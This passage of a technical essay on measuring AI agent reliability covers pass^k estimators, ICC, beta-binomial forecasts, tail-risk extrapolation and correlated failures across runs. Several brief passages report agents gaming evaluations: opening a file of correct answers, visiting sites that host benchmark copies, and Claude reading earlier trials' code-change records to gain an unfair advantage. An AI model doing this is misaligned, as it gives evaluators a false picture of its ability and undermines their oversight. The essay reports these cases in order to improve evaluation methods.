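where H(t) is the risk that has accumulated by time t and Z is a multiplier specific to the task. The chance of four successes is p^4, which is the same as multiplying H(t) by four. If risk grew in proportion to human time, four runs of a one-hour task would be as risky as one run of a four-hour task with the same Z, and the horizon would shrink by a factor of four however unequal the tasks were. It shrank less than that. In Zhao's model this means that risk grows faster than in proportion to time. Errors may compound as a run goes on, or human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Zhao concludes that METR's data can't separate these explanations, and that doing so would require testing the same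 task at several lengths.

### Other measurements of the spread

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured ICCs directly, with 64 runs per question, on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA's questions are for general-purpose assistants and may require web searches, calculations and reading files, while FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. The tests date from October 2025, and the FRAMES sample had only 50 questions.

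| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o with search | 22.7% | 0.561 |
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 with search | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o with search | 23.2% | 0.662 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 with search | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o with search | 6.6% | 0.304 |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 with search | 44.2% | 0.629 |
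| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.735 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.496 |

GPT-4o nearly always failed the level 3 questions, and two of its runs on the same question disagreed only about 9% of the time. GPT-5's runs on level 1, which have the highest ICC in the table, disagreed about 10% of the time. The paper treats an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability and calls single-run results for GPT-4o on level 3 essentially unreliable, which is too harsh. The ICC there is low mainly because an accuracy of 6.6% leaves little total variance, so a small amount of run-to-run variation makes up a large share of it.

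Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the work of Rabanser and colleagues, scores 15 agents on outcome consistency in GAIA and the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The agents ran each task five times, according to *New Paper*, the team's post in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The agents' averages range from 0.55 to 0.87.

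An agent can get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. Consistency and accuracy together give a better picture of the spread between tasks. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the consistency score determines the average variation between runs of one task, and the accuracy determines the total variation. When the two benchmarks are treated as one pool of tasks, the 15 agents have ICCs of roughly 0.45 to 0.75. The original version of the metric mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so scores from the preprint are the share of tasks whose runs all had the same result and are not comparable with the current scores.

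In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent setups on 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. They ran tasks five times under identical conditions and classed each score as a pass, a partial result or a fail. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed result between runs. The rest got the same result every time, even though full agreement is harder with three possible results than with two. They excluded runs that broke down for outside reasons, such as a crashed test environment, so these shares describe the agents better than a raw count would.

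### Why an agent always fails some tasks

A task that an agent fails 20 times out of 20 may be too hard for it, or the task may be broken. When the Princeton team audited their own software, they found that a missing component made the agent fail every GAIA task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, whatever the model's ability. They also found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answers, and that it sometimes went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Leaks like these can let an agent reliably get a hard question right. Time limits can also produce consistent failures. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* stopped any run that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so an agent that needed longer for a question would have failed it every time.

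Comparing models on the same tasks puts an upper limit on how many of the tasks can be broken. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once. Astra failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs, so Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 of those under the same grader. Broken tasks can therefore explain at most about a fifth of Astra's consistent failures. Li, Ko and colleagues had also reviewed every task by hand and removed those with broken tools, ambiguous goals or no clear correct outcome.

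Sediqin and colleagues test for faulty grading more directly by rerunning the benchmark's own grader on the saved output. Some work that had been recorded as a pass scored zero. Their method also separates substantive failures from packaging errors, such as a file in the wrong format. An agent that found the right answer but always saved it in the wrong format would fail every time. To check that passes reflect real work, they trace whether the values in an answer came from the agent's computations or inputs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) survived all their checks, which included staying in the same band across repeated runs. On Terminal-Bench, a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 recorded passes survived, and instability was the main reason for rejection.

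Missing knowledge is another possible cause, because an agent that lacks a fact will lack it in every run. If so, supplying the information should narrow the spread. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* ran GPT-4o on FRAMES with and without web search. Search raised accuracy from 38.2% to 63.5%, so missing information had caused many failures. But the ICC barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.735. Search made more questions easy but left the rest as uneven as before. With 50 questions, the comparison could easily miss a moderate change.

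An ambiguous request could lead to a middling success rate if the agent interprets it differently from run to run, or to failure every time if the agent always chooses the same wrong interpretation. Requests in Thinkingbox often leave out details that the agent has to ask for, and the simulated user words its replies differently each time. This variation doesn't seem to explain why some models have so many mixed tasks. In a sample of 1,000 conversations per model, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 received almost the same number of follow-up messages (512 and 527), but GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 tasks and Opus on 160.

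Agents might also repeat themselves because their software allows little randomness. Li, Ko and colleagues ran most models, including Astra, at a temperature of 1, which keeps the model's full range of choices open. The setting therefore did not force Astra to give the same result each time, though a model can still put nearly all its probability on one course of action. If it does, the outcome may depend on incidental wording, and a small change to the request could turn constant failure into constant success. Running the same task in several paraphrases would reveal this. The Princeton team tested paraphrased instructions and found that sensitivity to rewording varied substantially between models.

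None of these studies can divide the spread neatly among its causes. Re-grading identifies faulty scores, comparing models rules out tasks that none of them could pass, and paraphrasing tests for accidents of wording. Li, Ko and colleagues classified failed runs and put 97% of Astra's under tool use, a category that includes failing to recover from an error message or an unsuccessful search. They describe these labels as observable symptoms and do not claim they are causes. For example, an agent might mishandle a tool error because it misread the company's policy several steps earlier.

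### What fine-tuning does to the spread

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version fine-tuned, or trained further, by reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox tasks outside the 507-task test set. The average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and estimates of pass^k also rose. The chance of at least one success in five runs did not change significantly, and in 20 runs it was almost the same for both versions.

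Li, Ko and colleagues' training method helps to explain this pattern because it concentrated on tasks that the model could already do some of the time. They ran the original model on candidate training tasks and kept those on which it seemed to succeed between 8% and 90% of the time. During training, the model attempted each task eight times, and the software adjusted it to favor the actions in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts had the same result, there was nothing to compare, so the software replaced that group with another.

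On the test set, the observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are noise, but 164 were larger than the 95% margin of error for a single task, and chance alone would produce about 25 that large. The pass rate rose most on the online bank's tasks, by 14.5 percentage points, and least on the retailer's, by 3.9 points. The original model failed 54 tasks in all 20 runs. The fine-tuned model also failed 35 of these every time, but passed the other 19 at least once. Overall pass@20 hardly changed, so the fine-tuned model must have failed every run on a similar number of tasks that the original had passed at least once.

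Milletarì and Kundu conclude that fine-tuning made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without greatly extending the range of tasks it could solve. The evidence fits, but pass@20 is not a sensitive test of that range, because the original model already passed 89% of tasks at least once in 20 runs, which left little room for improvement.

Fine-tuning also made the tasks more unequal. Calculated from standard errors as before, the ICC of Qwen3.8-27B rose from about 0.47 to 0.58, and the chance that two runs of a task disagree fell from 27% to 20%. Li, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned two other Qwen models by training only a small set of added weights. The ICC rose from about 0.45 to 0.60 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from about 0.31 to 0.52 for the 9-billion-parameter one. The power formula is therefore less accurate for an agent after this kind of training, even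 though the agent performs better.

### Models with many tasks in the middle

Tasks that either always succeed or always fail are much more common for Astra and Claude Opus 5 than for most other models. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 of the 507 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B on 415 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 411. On tasks with mixed results, the outcome of one run is little help in predicting the next.

A task can have mixed results even if its success rate is far from one half. An agent with a 95% chance of success on a task has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs, and the task will then count as mixed. The ICC is a better guide to how unequal the tasks are. It would be 0.33 if success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1 if every task either always succeeded or always failed. Kimi's ICC is 0.47, so its success probabilities are more concentrated toward 0 and 1 than an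 even spread, but still far from the all-or-nothing case.

The success rates of weak models across tasks instead have a single peak, near zero. Grok-4.3 failed 274 tasks every time, and Mistral Large 3, which succeeded in only 4.7% of its runs, failed 378 every time. Neither model passed any task every time. Such models have a pass^20 of zero or close to it, so the power formula's error is tiny in percentage points. But their pass@20 is still far below what the corresponding formula predicts. For Mistral Large 3, that formula gives 61%, and the measured figure is 25%.

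It is unclear whether agents become more polarized as they improve. On Thinkingbox, the ICC is about 0.51 for GPT-5.2, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra, but these are four models from one company on one benchmark. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had a lower ICC than GPT-4o despite its higher accuracy. The Princeton team found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to approach a task.

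## Estimating k-trial reliability from a limited number of runs

An evaluator observes only a count of successes on each task, such as 19 in 20 runs, not the task's success probability. With n runs per task, these counts give an unbiased estimate of pass^k for every k up to n. For larger k, any estimate depends on an assumption about how success probabilities are distributed across tasks, and testing more tasks does not remove the need for that assumption.

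### Counting the groups of runs that all succeed

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task. If an evaluator picks k different runs at random from the n, the chance that all of them are successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is zero when c is less than k. The average of this quantity over tasks is the standard estimate of pass^k.

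In the invented four-task example, the agent passed task C on runs 1 and 4 out of five. Only one of the ten possible pairs of runs has two passes, so the estimate of p² for task C is 0.1. Tasks A and B contribute 1 each and task D contributes 0, so the average over the four tasks gives a pass^2 of 52.5%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. If runs are independent given the task, any k runs all succeed with probability p^k. The estimator is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds, so its expected value is also p^k. The groups overlap, which affects the variance but not the expected value. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance from the probability that two random groups share a given number of runs.

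Bjarnason and colleagues applied this estimator to their ten runs of each SWE-bench Verified task, which give 252 possible groups of five per task. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 34.4% of tasks on average and had a pass^5 of 15.5%, while the power formula would have given 0.5%. Devstral-2, in the harness where it performed better, solved 63.5% on average and had a pass^5 of 49.1%, compared with 10.3% from the power formula.

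When k equals n, there is only one group of runs, so the estimate is the share of tasks the agent passes in every run. Rupawalla reports pass^8 from eight runs this way, and Gemini scores zero on the 25 single-turn banking tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of similar work, a true pass^8 as high as 11% would be consistent with that result at the 95% level.

### The upward bias of the plug-in estimate

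The plug-in method used for the published Thinkingbox figures estimates p^k as (c/n)^k. For task C this gives 0.4² = 0.16 instead of 0.1, which raises the pass^2 of the whole set from 52.5% to 54%. Milletarì and Kundu attribute the difference to drawing runs with replacement, which allows the same successful run to be counted twice, although a second run might have failed.

For k = 2 the bias has a simple form. The expected value of (c/n)² is

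p² + p(1 − p)/n

and the second term is the sampling variance of the observed rate. Sampling noise makes tasks look more unequal than they are, and inequality between tasks raises pass^k. If every task had p = 0.7 and the agent ran each one five times, the observed rates would still scatter. The plug-in pass^2 would average 53.2%, although the true value is 49%. The problem gets worse as k grows. With p = 0.7 on every task and 20 runs per task, the true pass^20 is 0.08%, while the plug-in estimate averages 1.2%.

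The Thinkingbox results show the bias in real data. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, so the unbiased estimate of its pass^20 is 8.7%. Li, Ko and colleagues report a plug-in figure of 11.75%, about a third higher. The difference comes from tasks with a few failures, which add to the plug-in estimate but not to the unbiased one. Grok-4.3 has a published pass^20 of 0.72%, although it did not succeed in all 20 runs on any task.

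Li, Ko and colleagues chose the plug-in method despite its known bias because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so cannot distinguish between models on difficult tasks. That is a fair reason when comparing two models on one task, but a weaker one when averaging over 507 tasks, because random errors largely cancel across tasks and a bias in one direction does not. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.2, 9.0% to 14.5%, excludes the unbiased estimate. Li, Ko and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling tasks, which leaves the bias in every resample.

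### Why n runs cannot determine pass^k beyond n

The unbiased estimator works only up to k = n because of a limit in the data themselves. With n runs per task, the data are the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n successes. These n + 1 shares add up to 1, so only n of them are independent. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the shares are equivalent to the first n moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Since pass^k is the average of p^k, the shares determine it up to k = n. For larger k, they generally leave a range of possible values, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

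With two runs per task, one can estimate only the mean success rate and the ICC, the share of variance that lies between tasks. The four agents described earlier with a mean of 0.70 and an ICC of 0.30 would produce the same two-run data, but their pass^8 ranges from 13.4% to 41.2%.

Three runs per task leave a similar ambiguity. Suppose one agent's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second agent has p = 0.211 on half of its tasks and p = 0.789 on the other half. For both agents, a quarter of tasks have no successes in three runs, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. No number of additional tasks with three runs each could tell them apart. But their longer-run reliability differs greatly:

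| Success probabilities across tasks | pass^3 | pass^10 | pass^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 25% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.211 on half, 0.789 on half | 25% | 4.7% | 0.04% |

Singh and Singh construct the same kind of pair for 64 runs per task. The two distributions give identical 64-run counts, but one leads to a slow, power-law decline and the other eventually to an exponential one. Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (2026), which Milletarì and Kundu cite, also studies how far the data can determine pass@k beyond the observed number of runs.

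A few runs per task are sometimes enough to determine pass^k for larger k. If an unlimited number of tasks never gave mixed results in two runs, every task's success probability p would have to be 0 or 1, and pass^k would be the same for all k. Some other patterns of results also leave little uncertainty. To see how much uncertainty remains with real data, Singh and Singh used a public record of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models. They calculated what an evaluator with 16 or 64 attempts per problem, but unlimited problems of the same kind, could conclude about the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. That share is equivalent to pass^1000 with success and failure swapped.

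| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains programming problems. Going from 16 to 64 attempts almost removes the ambiguity in all four cases. A real evaluation with around 130 problems would also have sampling error, so its ranges would be wider than these.

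Singh and Singh also give a cruder limit that requires only pass^n. In pass^k terms, the value for any k above n lies between (pass^n)^(k/n) and pass^n. The upper end holds because more runs can't raise pass^k, and the lower end follows from Jensen's inequality. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on 45.6% of Thinkingbox tasks, so its pass^100 should lie between 2% and 46%, before allowing for sampling error.

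### Beta-binomial forecasts

Narrowing such a range requires a model, and the usual choice is the beta-binomial. It assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If B stands for the beta function, the probability of c successes in n runs is then

C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β)

The analyst chooses the α and β that best match the observed counts, then uses the product formula for the beta distribution to calculate pass^k for any k. For Astra, an α of about 0.10 and a β of about 0.07 match its mean and ICC. With these values, the predicted pass^100 is 40% and the predicted pass^1000 is 34%.

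*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) finds that standard methods of fitting curves to pass@k predict poorly when samples are few, and proposes a beta-binomial method instead. Modeling the counts directly is an improvement because it separates sampling noise from real differences between tasks. But a model can fit the counts well and still forecast badly. An even spread from 0 to 1 is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so an analyst who fitted a beta-binomial to the three-run data above would match the counts perfectly and forecast a pass^30 of 3.2%, even if the true value were 0.04%.

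Singh and Singh tested beta-binomial forecasts against the Llama record, fitting the model to the results that 64 attempts per problem would give. They smoothed the success rates slightly so that a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts would not count as impossible. The forecast share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was 33% and 43% too high for the two MATH sets and 6% too high for CodeContests. For GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001%, about 1/200 of the 0.21% estimated from the full record.

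The GSM8K error came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve that fits those 126 problems assigns almost no probability to one so much harder. The 64-attempt counts contained enough information to determine the answer almost exactly, but the beta-binomial estimate was still wrong. A fitted curve could fail in the same way for an agent with one dangerous task among many safe ones, so it helps to look at the outlying tasks before trusting the curve.

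### What a perfect record shows

An agent with success probability p = 0.95 on a task succeeds in all of 20 runs 36% of the time. After 20 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability q is about 14%, the solution to (1 − q)^20 = 0.05. For larger n, the bound after n runs without a failure is close to 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that a task's failure probability is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

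Software can report a standard error of zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, because the usual estimate inserts that rate into p(1 − p)/n. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this does not show that the true probability is exactly 0 or 1.

Results on an agent's other tasks can sharpen the estimate. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a task with n successes in n runs has an expected failure probability on the next run of

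β / (α + β + n)

Under the beta distributions that match their Thinkingbox results, a task passed in all 20 runs has an expected failure probability of about 0.4% for Astra and 2.3% for Kimi-K3. Astra would be expected to pass another 20 runs in a row on about 95% of such tasks, and Kimi-K3 on about 72%. A perfect record is stronger evidence of reliability for Astra because few of its tasks have intermediate success rates. Both predictions depend on the shape of the distribution near p = 1, where 20 runs give little information.

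Clean runs on one task are little evidence about another. If 1% of tasks always lead to a violation and the rest never do, then even after a thousand clean runs of one task, the risk on another task chosen at random is still about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks always lead to a violation, an evaluator would need a clean run on each of 299 different tasks drawn at random.

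### The variance of a benchmark average

Repeated runs of the same tasks also add less precision to the average success rate than their number suggests. Let an evaluator draw M tasks at random and run each one N times, and let τ² be the variance of p across tasks. The observed success rate of one task varies for two reasons. Its p differs from the mean, which contributes τ², and its N runs are a finite sample, which contributes p(1 − p)/N. The average over M independent tasks therefore has variance

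(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M

where E stands for the mean over tasks. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

Dividing this variance by μ(1 − μ)/(MN), the value for MN independent runs, gives the design effect. Since τ² is ρμ(1 − μ) and E[p(1 − p)] is (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ), where ρ is the ICC, the ratio simplifies to

1 + (N − 1)ρ

For Astra on Thinkingbox, with N = 20 and an ICC of about 0.85, the design effect is 17, so its 10,140 runs estimate the average about as precisely as 590 independent runs would. Running each task 20 times instead of once reduced the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.0 percentage points. Kimi's ICC is lower, so the same 20 runs reduced its standard error more, from 2.2 to 1.55 points.

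Milletarì and Kundu used a simulation to show how treating repeated runs of the same task as independent understates the standard error. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48.25%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points. A 95% interval would extend about 14 points either side of the average using the correct standard error, but only 5 points using the incorrect one. With more runs of the same 20 tasks, the correct standard error levels off, while the incorrect one keeps shrinking toward zero.

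Resampling whole tasks is a practical way to get an interval that accounts for correlation between runs of the same task. Rupawalla did this for Bank-World, keeping each task's eight runs together, and found a 95% interval of 39.5% to 70.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the single-turn tasks. Treating the 200 runs as independent would give roughly 48% to 62%.

These formulas describe uncertainty about a wider population of tasks. If only the listed tasks matter, the τ² term disappears and more runs can make the average as precise as needed. For the online bank's tasks in Thinkingbox, Milletarì and Kundu report standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points for two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, but only 1.2 points for the difference between them. Run-to-run noise alone would produce about the same 1.2 points, so this figure is a good guide to whether fine-tuning helped on those 104 tasks, but it understates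 the uncertainty about how much fine-tuning would help on other bank tasks.

### Run-to-run noise on a fixed benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Even with the tasks fixed, the gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in one harness. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread, and the standard deviation at that temperature reached 1.8 points.

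Many papers compare agents using one run per task, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. If each single-run score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A researcher would need about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the 5% significance level.

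The size of this noise also gives a rough measure of how much success rates differ between tasks. If every task had the same 63.5% success rate, Devstral-2's scores would have a standard deviation of 2.15 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.1 points, which implies an ICC of roughly 0.7. The same calculation gives roughly 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview at its 34.4% average. These estimates are imprecise because each standard deviation comes from only ten scores. They also assume that different tasks in the same pass vary independently. A fault that affected many tasks at once would make the scores vary more and lower the estimated ICC.

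### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

For a fixed total of MN runs, the variance of the average is proportional to 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so it is smallest with one run per task and as many tasks as possible. In practice a new task also costs money to write and check. If preparing a task costs as much as a runs, minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives

N = √(a(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a task costs as much as 100 runs, this formula suggests about four runs per task for an agent with Astra's ICC and about eleven for one with Kimi's.

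Estimating pass^k without a statistical model requires at least k runs per task, and the best way to divide runs among tasks depends on how much the success rate varies from task to task. The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for several ways of dividing 4,000 runs when new tasks are free. It compares the agent whose per-task success rates follow a Beta(0.7, 0.3) distribution, which has a pass^8 of 40.8%, with one that has p = 0.70 on every task and a pass^8 of 5.8%.

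| Tasks × runs | Average, Beta(0.7, 0.3) | pass^8, Beta(0.7, 0.3) | pass^8, all tasks at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 1 | 0.7 | no unbiased estimate | no unbiased estimate |
| 500 × 8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 250 × 16 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 40 × 100 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

When an agent's success rate varies across tasks, it is best to run each task k times and use the rest of the budget on new tasks. Extra runs of the same task are more useful when success rates are equal, because every task is then equally informative and the extra runs create many more groups of k runs. Most measured agents have success rates that vary considerably across tasks, so exactly k runs per task is a sensible starting point. An evaluator who also wants to forecast reliability beyond k trials has reason to run at least some tasks more than k times, as the Llama results show.

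An evaluator who needs only pass^k can stop running a task at its first failure, because the k runs can then no longer all succeed. For the Beta(0.7, 0.3) agent and k = 8, this takes an average of 4.7 runs per task instead of 8, so 4,000 runs cover about 860 tasks and the standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.7 points. The pooled success rate from these runs would be far too high, at about 87% instead of 70%, because tasks the agent does well on get more runs. The first run of each task still gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate. Singh and Singh likewise caution that if a plan chooses the number of runs based on earlier results, the analysis has to account for that plan.

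### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

When violations are rare, even hundreds of runs per task may not produce one. Jones and colleagues address this by measuring very small probabilities directly and extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test to the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment. In most of their experiments, they used the probabilities a language model assigns to each token to calculate how likely it was to produce a particular harmful text, rather than counting violations in repeated samples. This avoids the limit that n runs place on how precisely p can be estimated, but the forecast still requires extrapolating beyond the tested queries.

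Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among high-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend it to find the probability that only one query in n should exceed. This is their forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

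On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 1 in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Continuing the line gives a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly record no violation, but extrapolating from its probabilities would suggest a problem at a larger scale.

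Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They report that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close.

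The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for an alternative that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. This is an important safety advantage, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it seems. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and that a small set may not reach the extreme tail. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that would fail if attackers adapted to the model's refusals.

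*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a related forecast on 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each). Risk estimates on 30% of the queries closely predicted the chance that the worst query in the other 70% would exceed a given level of risk. This extrapolation is much shorter than the hundredfold one by Jones and colleagues, and the test would also be easier if paraphrases of the same query fell on both sides of the split.

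Either approach is harder to apply to agents. A developer can calculate the probability of one fixed harmful text in a single pass through the model, but an agent can reach a violation through many different sequences of actions, each depending on what its tools return. Estimating the probability of a violation usually means running the agent many times, so the estimate is again limited by what n runs can show.

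## Failures that share a cause across runs

The estimates so far mostly assume that runs of a task are independent. But if a search service goes down for an hour, every run launched in that hour may fail. A shared cause like this makes k runs more likely to all succeed or all fail. Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect on the totals, so telling the two apart requires knowing which runs took place together.

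### An outage that affects one batch in ten

Residual correlation is the correlation between two runs of the same task that remains after allowing for the task's success probability, p. If the runs are independent, both succeed with probability p². The residual covariance is the actual probability that both succeed minus p², and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the residual correlation.

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task under normal conditions and 5% of the time during an outage, and outages affect one batch in ten. Its average success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. Eight runs in eight separate batches all succeed with probability 0.86^8, or 29.9%. Eight runs in the same batch either all escape the outage or all meet it, so the probability is

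0.9 × 0.95^8 + 0.1 × 0.05^8 = 59.7%

Two runs in the same batch both succeed 81.25% of the time, compared with 73.96% for two runs in separate batches. The residual correlation within a batch is therefore 0.0729/0.1204, or about 0.61.

The same outage makes immediate retries much less useful. A failed run raises the probability that an outage is under way from 10% to 68%, so a retry in the same batch succeeds only 34% of the time, compared with 86% for a retry in a later batch. All eight runs fail in about one batch in 15. If each run were in a separate batch, all eight would fail in about one set of eight in 7 million.

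An evaluator who launches 1,000 runs in a single batch will measure a success rate close to 95%, or close to 5% if there is an outage, and never the 86% average across batches. The usual standard error for 1,000 independent runs is about 1 percentage point or less, but the true success rate varies between batches with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Adding runs to the same batch does not reduce this variation. An evaluator needs 29 batches for a 95% chance of including at least one with an outage.

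The correct pass^8 depends on how the runs are spaced. It is 59.7% for someone who runs the same job eight times in one night and 29.9% for someone who runs it once a week for eight weeks.

### Shared causes in an evaluation

A shared cause produces residual correlation only if it varies during the evaluation. If it stays the same, it is part of the setup and only changes p.

Limits on computing resources can cause many runs to fail for the same reason. In Anthropic's tests of a coding benchmark, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8% when the cluster stopped any run that exceeded its allotted resources, and 0.5% when there was no limit. Tripling the allotment cut the rate to 2.1% without significantly changing the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. A shared fault makes runs' final results more correlated only if it stops some that would have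 succeeded. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. A constant limit makes this look like a hard task, but if memory is short only when the cluster is busy, runs launched in the same busy period tend to fail together.

A run can also affect later runs through what it leaves behind. Anthropic's developer guide lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of correlated failures. In some internal tests, Claude also gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. Starting each run in a clean environment prevents both problems.

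A model's provider may update the model, or the servers it runs on, partway through an evaluation. An agent that keeps a memory between runs can change even without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, give the example of a system that tracks a military situation across shifts. It passes its own inferences to the next shift along with the observations, without marking which is which, so one mistaken inference could affect many later runs. Its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Richard, Frase and colleagues also argue that independence between trials is less credible for agents because an early variation in a run affects every later step, but this effect does not link two runs that start from the same clean state.

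Prompts and simulated users create correlation if they differ between batches. An evaluator might try one prompt template on Monday and another on Tuesday, or use one simulated customer personality for a whole batch. The personality experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests the effect could be large.

A faulty grader usually affects every batch in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults, including a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After the team fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Repeating the runs could not have revealed the grading fault, because the grader would have rejected the same correct answer every time.

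### The correlated-trial theorem and its diagnostic

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* models a run as a path through a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, that ends in success or failure. Let R be the probability that a run ends in success. The paper's correlated-trial theorem extends the inequality for unequal tasks to runs that share any hidden condition, ξ. Given ξ, each run succeeds with probability p(ξ) and the runs are independent, and the average of p(ξ) over all conditions is R. Then, with E standing for that average,

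pass^k = E[p(ξ)^k] ≥ R^k

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p(ξ))^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^k

The proof is the same as for unequal tasks, with hidden conditions in place of tasks. In the outage example, ξ records whether there is an outage.

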